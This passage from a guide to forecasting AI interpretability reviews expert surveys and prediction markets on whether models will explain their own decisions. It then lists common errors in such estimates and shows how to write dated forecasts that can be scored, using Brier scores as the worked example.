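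The largest survey is Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and they asked some of them whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. The answers were:

- very unlikely (below 10%): 26%
- unlikely (10 to 40%): 35%
- even odds: 20%
- likely (60 to 90%): 15%
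- very likely (above 90%): 5%

Taking the middle of each range gives an average of about 36%. The question was whether an AI would correctly explain its own decisions in a way people can understand, so the average is only a rough guide to whether researchers could explain a model's mechanisms. When Grace and colleagues asked whether at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately, the median answer was 50%. The later date probably accounts for some of the difference, but "at least some systems" is also an easier condition to meet than "typical systems".

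The survey predates most of the findings about networks that a forecaster would use today, and Grace and colleagues note that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. The wording of such questions can also change the answers a great deal. The date by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task was 17 years away when they asked for the year, but 34 years away when they asked for the probability by certain fixed years.

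On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, a question written by Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whether researchers will, by the end of 2026, have understood a useful kind of pattern inside a language model that was unknown to AI and cognitive science in 2006. One copy of the page shows a price of 11%, with 802 traders. This doesn't imply an 89% chance of opacity, because the answer would still be no if researchers explained a whole model and every mechanism was of a kind already known in 2006. Yudkowsky also decides the outcome by personal judgement, and traders have disagreed about what would count.

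The Manifold market *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* stood at 33%, with only eight traders. It resolves once the research community broadly agrees that GPT-2 is fully understood, so, as a commenter on Manifold pointed out, it can never resolve to "no". The 33% is not a usable forecast because the market sets no date by which GPT-2 must be understood.

### Errors to look for in an estimate

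A reader checking someone else's estimate can usually test it without knowing much about neural networks. These errors are the most likely:

- The standard changes partway through. The forecaster takes a prior from claims about complete knowledge, for example, and then applies the result to a single question.
- The prior already includes the evidence. A prior based on how often claims of opacity prove true should not go up again because people have called this model opaque.
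- The forecaster bases q on the number of years that have passed, without asking how many people were working on the problem or whether they had suitable tools.
- Several results from one method count as independent successes, or several failures of one method count as independent failures.
- The forecaster combines a low q with a prediction that success would take many decades.
- "Not by 2030" turns into "never", or the reverse.
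- The forecaster misreads a survey's categories. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reported that only 5% of researchers believed leading models would truthfully explain their reasoning by 2028. That was the share who chose "very likely", and another 15% chose "likely".
- A prediction about opinions becomes a prediction about events. A comment under *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, describes such a case. Experts had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The institute first reported their average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, and corrected it after readers objected.

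It also helps to redo the calculation with each input set to the least favourable value that seems reasonable. If the result rises from 10% to 60%, the forecaster should report that range as well as the single figure.

### Recording predictions that can be scored

No one can confirm a prediction that a model will never be understood, because researchers might still succeed later. A forecaster who expects permanent opacity can instead predict that specific results won't arrive by specific dates.

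The wording of a forecast has to specify in advance what would make it correct. On Manifold's *By 2028 will we be able to identify distinct submodules/algorithms within LLMs?*, traders asked whether a part of a model that only calculates dates would qualify, and whether researchers had to find it among the model's own neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes people who foresee an event correctly but lose their bets on a technicality in the rules. A record of predictions can likewise show a correct forecast as wrong if its rules don't match what the forecaster meant.

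Measures researchers already use can supply much of the wording. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests replacing a model's internal activity with values predicted from written explanations and checking whether the model still works as well. Google DeepMind recommends tests with known answers, such as giving a model a hidden goal and asking researchers who don't know the goal to find it.

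A usable entry might assign a 10% probability to this forecast: "By 31 December 2029, an independent team will replace the outputs of all the neurons in a public language model of at least 10 billion parameters with values predicted from written descriptions, and the model will keep 90% of its improvement over a named smaller model on a named collection of text." The entry should also state who will judge the result, what happens if nobody runs the test, and the date of the forecast. A second entry should cover whether people can follow the descriptions as a whole, which this test doesn't show.

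After the date passes, the forecaster can calculate a *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If researchers have not explained most of the model's mechanisms within five years, the optimist's 15% scores 0.0225 and the pessimist's 24% scores 0.0576. If they have, the scores are about 0.72 and 0.58.

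One such result would be weak evidence about which of the two is the better forecaster. Another five years of failure would also move them further apart on "never", to 12% for the optimist and 82% for the pessimist. They would learn more from many smaller predictions with earlier dates, especially about results they disagree on. They could keep a simple record like the online post *2025 in AI predictions*, which lists dated predictions and marks each one afterwards. One prediction was that an AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, by the end of 2025. The post marked it false because the highest score was 37.2%.
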